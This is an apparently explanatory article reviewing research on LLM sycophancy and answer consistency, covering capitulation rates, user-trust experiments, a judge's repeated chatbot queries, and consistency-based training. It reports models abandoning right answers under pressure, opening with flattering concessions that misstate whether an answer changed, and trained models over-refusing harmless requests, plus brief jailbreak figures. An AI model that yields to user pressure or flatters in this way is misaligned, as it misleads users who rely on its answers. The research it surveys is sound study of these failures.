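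Most of this did not show up in short replies. When Qwen3-4B was limited to 96 tokens, it usually ran out of room before it could work through the problem again. The limit reduced corrections much more than sycophancy. When Lee made OLMo answer immediately, it never changed an answer. Gemma likewise never changed an answer when given neutral advice with its own answer in view. Gemma's perfect consistency may therefore partly result from having to answer with a single letter.

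A concession was a poor sign that OLMo had changed its answer. OLMo opened about 80 percent of its full replies to the MMLU questions with a phrase such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20 percent of its correct answers. A user who read only the first sentence would often have wrongly thought that OLMo had changed its answer.

The likelihood ratio doesn't tell the user whether to accept the new answer. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of right answers that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. A challenge gains (1 − a)c right answers and loses ak, so it raises accuracy only if

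a < c / (c + k)

At the rates at which OLMo changed right and wrong answers on the ARC questions, a challenge would raise its accuracy only if it started below 74.2 percent. It started at 76.6 percent, and the challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points, though a loss that small could be due to chance. OLMo was at least 2.9 times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, so a change was good reason to doubt its first answer. But so many of its first answers were right that, when it changed one, the first answer was still slightly more likely to be right than the new one. It therefore makes sense for a user who sees such a change to look the fact up.

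He and colleagues also use this formula to estimate where accuracy would end up after endless challenges. If the two rates stay constant from turn to turn, accuracy drifts towards c/(c + k), where gains and losses balance. For challenges that said "You are wrong" and reworded the question each time, they estimate that GPT-4o would fall from about 90 to 83 percent on MMLU, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from about 80 to 46 percent on the mathematics questions.

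Their estimates also give the ratio of c to k. GPT-4o corrected wrong answers at about five times the rate at which it abandoned right ones, but it still lost accuracy because it had few wrong answers to correct. The ratio for Claude 3.5 Haiku was about 0.8. GPT-4.1 nano gained about two points on a much harder exam, but it started at only 10 percent, and even random changes can help a model that does worse than guessing.

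When two small models changed an answer, the change may have told a user almost nothing about whether the first answer was right. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8 and 43.1 percent of cases, but from a wrong answer to the right one in only 12.5 and 14.0 percent. The paper rightly warns that these rates aren't symmetrical, because there are several wrong answers to switch to but only one right one. If the questions had four options and the models moved at random among the other three, they would have abandoned about 38 and 42 percent of their wrong answers. These rates are close to those for right answers, so the likelihood ratio would be close to one.

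This seems to improve as models grow. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared eight models from two families and found that larger models lost right answers less often relative to how often they repaired wrong ones. The two rates were about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Since models also replace some wrong answers with other wrong ones, models of that size already abandon wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Leading assistants are thought to be far larger, so they may do better still, but neither study tested one.

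### Which answers give way

A model that changes its answer when challenged could have been unsure of that answer, or it could yield to any objection. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in eleven mostly recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They gave the models 240 short first-person stories and asked whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. They had already collected 21 answers to every story from each model, so they knew on which stories its answers varied. They then replayed each conversation with an objection and, for comparison, with only a request to answer again.

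The table shows how much two kinds of objection increased the rate of changed verdicts, in percentage points.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How often a model gave way to a user's opinion did not predict how often it gave way when a user disputed its answer. Across ten models, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, although different wordings of the same kind of objection ranked the models very similarly. So if an assistant gives way when a user says "I'm not sure that's right", the user should expect it to do the same after similar objections on other subjects. But the user has no particular reason to expect it to adopt every opinion a user states, and even less reason to distrust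 answers that nobody has challenged.

Both kinds of objection had a larger effect when the model's own answers had been split, by nearly 40 percentage points on average. A stated opinion made Sonnet 5 change its verdict about 92 points more often on the ten stories where its answers had been most split, but only 17.5 points more often on those where all 21 answers had agreed. A change is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure. But the models were consistent on most of the stories, so even a small effect on those added up. In the three models most easily moved by an opinion, they accounted for about half of the total effect. A user who saw one of those models change its answer would have had little idea whether it had been unsure.

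Some changes had little to do with the objection. When the replayed conversation contained a verdict that a model rarely gave, most of the models tended to return to their usual verdict almost regardless of what the user said. After an unusual first answer, a model is likely to give its usual one whenever it answers again.

Moral verdicts have no answer key, so the stories can't show whether a change was for better or worse. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have right answers. When challenged, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. Users can see whether a new answer comes with a fresh calculation, and one that does deserves more trust than one that comes with only an apology. It still needs checking, because a written calculation could support a wrong answer.

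A model's confidence in its first answer also only partly predicts whether it will keep that answer when challenged. Lee found that Qwen3-4B, even with room for a full reply, abandoned 11.3 percent of the right answers it had given with at least 90 percent confidence. Li and colleagues found that the models they tested gave up 9.3 percent of right answers in the least confident third and 6.2 percent in the most confident third, a small difference.

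### Refusing to change a wrong answer

A model could avoid sycophancy by never changing an answer, but then it would never correct its mistakes. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) treats this as a separate failure, which it calls stubbornness. To test for stubbornness, it gives a model a passage that supports a different answer and checks whether the model keeps its original one. The passages are deliberately untrue, so a model that counts as stubborn may be keeping a correct answer. The test makes sense for an assistant that is supposed to answer from a document, but it is a less fair measure of whether an assistant accepts good evidence about the world.

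*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt the same suggestion from two sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 percent of the time when it came from the user and 27 percent when it came from an outside source described as reliable. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78 and 98 percent. Opus was much better at resisting suggestions from users, but it also often kept its answer when it should have changed it.

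Each model was about 1.3 times as likely to follow the reliable source as to follow the user. Opus changed its answers less often than Sonnet, but in relative terms it was no better at telling a reliable source from an ordinary one. Which model serves a user better depends on how often the user's suggestions are right. Sonnet would better serve someone who knows the subject well and corrects the assistant's mistakes, but Opus would be better for someone who often guesses.

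A model can resist false claims and still correct its own mistakes when challenged. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged models that answer questions about pictures, and compared the results with a version of the conversation without the challenge. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false claims least often, but it also corrected its mistakes least often. Grok 4.6 resisted false claims nearly as well and corrected its mistakes considerably more often.

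Lee looked for a similar separation inside the models. In one experiment with short replies, Lee changed Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it keep its answers. The rate at which it abandoned right answers fell from 6.1 percent to zero, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, and overall accuracy didn't improve. With long replies, Lee found that the signals that predicted a correction no longer helped to predict the loss of a right answer. Perhaps working through the problem again gives a model some chance of telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and without room to do that it can only be more or less willing to change.

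A user can run a rough version of this comparison by asking "Are you sure?" about questions whose answers they already know, including some that the assistant has got wrong. If the assistant keeps its right answers and corrects its wrong ones, its response to a challenge on an unfamiliar question is some evidence of whether its answer is right, but if it keeps or abandons all its answers, the response provides no such evidence.

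## Users' trust, and consistency as a training goal

Few users test an assistant on questions whose answers they already know. They trust it less when its answer changes and more when it repeats the same answer. Several experiments have measured this reaction and whether it helps people reject wrong answers.

### How people respond to contradictions

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person then read one, two or three passages by ChatGPT. Some passages gave the United Kingdom as the answer, which the researchers treated as correct, and others gave Germany. The table shows how many people switched, among those whose first answer differed from the one in all or most of the passages they read.

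| | Passages mostly or all right | Passages mostly or all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two passages against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people less willing to switch, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The groups were small, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. It was still reasonable for readers to trust all split answers less, even without knowing which were wrong, because a model's split answers are wrong more often than its unanimous ones.

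People who saw conflicting passages also rated the AI's ability about 0.16 standard deviations lower, and one asked how anyone could know which passage was accurate. Their average comprehension scores were similar to other participants' scores, but they did slightly better once the researchers controlled for how many passages were correct. This benefit appeared with two passages but not with three.

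Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied contradictions within a single reply in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, along with answers from a fictitious assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. In a pilot study, fewer than half of people had got each question right. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

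| Theta's reply contained | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only an answer | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although most participants never clicked a link.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent explanations and about 73 percent of those with none. So a contradiction roughly cancelled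 the persuasive effect of the explanation, but participants still accepted most of these answers.

Trust in wrong answers fell here, but the experiment can't show whether trust in right answers would also have fallen, because none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. The researchers also didn't assign the contradictions at random. They all arose on three questions, whose wrong answers may have been easier to spot for other reasons.

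In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then had them try again with follow-up prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". On the second attempt people changed only three of 47 answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for the increases was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. A model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it even if it is wrong, which means much of that confidence may have been unjustified.

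People can also rate an assistant as unreliable and still accept its individual answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a 2026 paper, participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, against 4.1 for a helpful one. On a final question, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded 61 percent of the people who disagreed with it.

Some changes even increase trust. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with an assistant that either kept a balanced position or moved towards the user's. Moving towards the user's position increased trust when the assistant's tone was neutral, but reduced it when the assistant also paid compliments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people's trust in a sycophantic assistant's ability was likewise 6 to 8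 percent higher. But in *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 15 of 16 people who relied on a sycophantic model throughout a task said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate.

These results may be compatible if people object to sycophancy mainly when they notice it. The participants in *Flattering to Deceive* had a strong hint that the model was sycophantic, because they used a customised model or typed an instruction to take their beliefs into account. A user whose assistant shifts to their view without saying so may not count the change as an inconsistency.

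Designers could show people disagreement on purpose. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people judged reviews with the help of a model's prediction. Seeing arguments both for and against the prediction, rather than only the argument for it, led them to accept fewer wrong predictions, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Either they also rejected more correct predictions, or the improvement in accuracy was too small to detect.

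### Answers that change between days

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and reported the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of its five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question.

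Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. It also found errors that a consistency check could easily miss. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

A chatbot's answer may also change from one day to the next because the facts have changed. If the government has changed a rule, a chatbot that changes its answer accordingly is more trustworthy than one that doesn't. A user who notices that an answer about benefits or voting has changed should therefore first check the date of the information behind each version.

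### A judge asks thirty times

Joseph Deleon robbed a convenience store by pointing a gun at the cashier across the counter. He left within about a minute, and nothing in the record suggests that he touched the cashier. American sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robber if anyone "was physically restrained". In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a federal appeals court held that its precedents required it to count Deleon's conduct as physical restraint.

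Judge Kevin Newsom agreed that the precedents were binding but thought them wrong, because the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" requires more than a threat. Dictionaries define the two words separately, so he asked ChatGPT and Claude what the whole phrase ordinarily means. Both described limiting someone's movement by force or with a device. He then asked Claude again and got a slightly different answer, which was worrying because a printed dictionary doesn't change between readings.

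To find out how much the answers varied, Newsom put the question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, opening a new chat every time. The 30 answers differed in length and in their examples, but all of them involved bodily contact or some physical object. Newsom drew two conclusions in a separate opinion, which did not affect the outcome:

1. Wildly different answers would have suggested that a model had no firm basis for any of them. Answers that share a common core justify more confidence that the core is right.
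2. Small differences are a virtue. If someone stopped people in the street and asked what the phrase means, their answers would also vary in detail around a common core, and that core is the ordinary meaning.

The first conclusion is sound, within limits. Newsom compared the meanings of the answers by hand, much as semantic entropy does. Newsom was also right to use new chats, and saw the need for them after realising that the second question to Claude had been in the same chat as the first. But 30 matching answers are much weaker evidence than agreement among 30 independent witnesses. Ten answers from one model mostly show what that model tends to write, and different models share many of their errors. At the average correlation Kohli found among nine models, three models would count as fewer than two independent voters.

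The second conclusion is harder to defend. Answers in a street survey vary because people differ, but a model's answers vary partly because of its temperature setting. Lowering the temperature would make them more alike without changing how anyone speaks English. Newsom had a law clerk ask an OpenAI model the question at temperature zero, and the answer was much the same. That supports the common core, but it doesn't show how many English speakers would call a cashier held at gunpoint physically restrained, because a model could give the same definition every time even if a third of them would.

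Newsom also asked only for a definition, while the dispute was about whether the definition covers a pointed gun. He acknowledges that other researchers have asked models to apply a phrase to the facts of a case, and answers to that kind of question can be much less stable. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave models the facts and both sides' arguments for 500 hard questions based on real cases, and asked which side should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, from the same families that Newsom used, sometimes chose different sides when asked the identical question again, even at temperature zero.

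The questions were chosen to be hard, so this instability doesn't show that the models are poor at settled law. Judges disagree on such questions too. In the same case, Judge Robin Rosenbaum counted at least five other appeals courts that require more than a pointed gun, and four that, like the court in *Deleon*, don't. A model that split its answers might reflect a real division of opinion, but a lawyer who asks once will see only one side of it. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues warn against trusting chatbots' answers about what legal texts mean.

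### Consistency from settings and stored replies

If people trust consistent assistants more, companies have a reason to make their assistants consistent. The easiest ways to do this don't add to what the model knows. A company can make a model always choose its highest-scoring token, fix the order of its arithmetic, or store a reply and send it to everyone who asks the same question.

Suppose an assistant is right on 80 percent of questions. When asked again in a new conversation, it repeats 90 percent of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. A matching second answer raises the probability that the first was right from 80 to 88 percent, and a different one lowers it to 44 percent. If the provider instead stores the first reply and sends it again, every second answer matches, and the probability stays at 80 percent. The assistant is just as accurate, but the user can no longer check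 an answer by asking again.

Providers have good reasons to remove variation. Two customers who ask the same question should usually get the same answer, and engineers can investigate a fault more easily if they can reproduce it. A provider could keep these benefits by storing one answer for reuse, but first measure how much the model's answers vary and tell the user if they were split.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

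Training can also make a model more consistent. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. Normally the reward depends on an answer key or on people's judgments. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a method called test-time reinforcement learning, which needs neither:

1. The model answers a question many times.
2. A program finds the most common answer.
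3. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. Training adjusts the model to earn more reward, and the process repeats.

This can make a model more accurate for the same reason that majority voting can. Suppose that on each of 70 questions out of 100, a model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. On each of the other 30, it gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time. If it answers each question once, it will get 48 right on average. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will get 70 right.

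Before training, self-agreement was higher on questions where the model's most common answer was right (60 percent) than on those where it was wrong (50 percent). After training, the model gave the same answer every time on all 100 questions, so its 30 remaining mistakes were all stable errors. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points, but self-agreement could no longer be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

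In practice, unlike in the example, training on one question affects the others, and the results can be better than the example allows. *TTRL* reports that trained models could outperform the majority votes that supplied their rewards, and came close to models trained on the same questions with the right answers. The models probably learned better ways of reasoning from questions where the majority was right, which then changed the majority answer on some of the others.

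The same process can entrench a mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can earn the reward and gain a larger share of the votes in each round. Suppose a wrong answer starts with 40 percent of a model's sampled answers and the right one with 30 percent, and each round doubles the odds of the rewarded answer. After four rounds, the wrong answer's share is 91 percent and the right one's is 4 percent. A user who asked several times would probably have seen conflicting answers before the training, but would usually get the same wrong answer after it.

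Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote discards information about the other answers, so a narrow majority earns the same reward as an overwhelming one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak, and its method rewards an answer only if agreement meets a strict standard. That should help with narrow majorities, but not when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, as GPT-4.1 often did on graduate-level science questions.

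*Tool Verification* instead checks answers with an outside tool, which can overturn a wrong majority answer. This is more promising where such a tool exists, because the reward depends on something other than the model's own answers. For other cases, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have lacked a formal account of when a model's majority answers are reliable enough to train on.

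### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Developers also use consistency to reduce sycophancy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, take a question and add a sentence in which the user favours a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" They then train the model to give the same reply that it gave to the question alone. A second version trains the model's internal activity, rather than its words, to be the same with or without the opinion.

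The researchers tested both versions on four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using multiple-choice questions. Both versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts without making the models less accurate on plain questions. For example, the smallest Gemma model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49 percent of the time before training and 64 percent after training on its internal activity.

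The method trains the model on its own replies, so it doesn't need an answer key to produce them. But if the model's reply to the plain question is wrong, training teaches it to keep that wrong answer when a user disagrees. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training assumes a model already behaves well on plain prompts, and could otherwise make it consistently unsafe.

The training may have made the model less willing to accept correction, but the test could not show this because the users in both the training and the test suggested only wrong answers. A model that ignored every suggestion would have got a perfect score for avoiding sycophancy, but it would serve users badly if their suggestions were usually right.

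The researchers warn that a trained model might ignore too much, and their jailbreak results give some evidence of this. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request, for example as role-play. Training on replies cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini on one test from 67.8 to 2.9 percent, but it also made the model substantially less willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful. The researchers partly attribute this to how they chose the training settings, and expect that adding examples of harmless requests would fix it.

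It is also unclear whether the training would help once a user disputes an answer. In the experiments, the user gave an opinion along with the question, before the model had answered. Huang and Zhang found that a model's tendency to adopt a stated opinion is a poor predictor of its tendency to change its answer when a user disputes it, so a developer would have to test the two separately.

Training that only makes a model change its answers less often doesn't make the remaining changes better evidence of a mistake. To achieve that, developers would need to include both correct and mistaken users in the training, and reward the model for telling good reasons from bad ones. They would also need an answer key or some other outside check, because the model's first answer can't show when the user was right to object.
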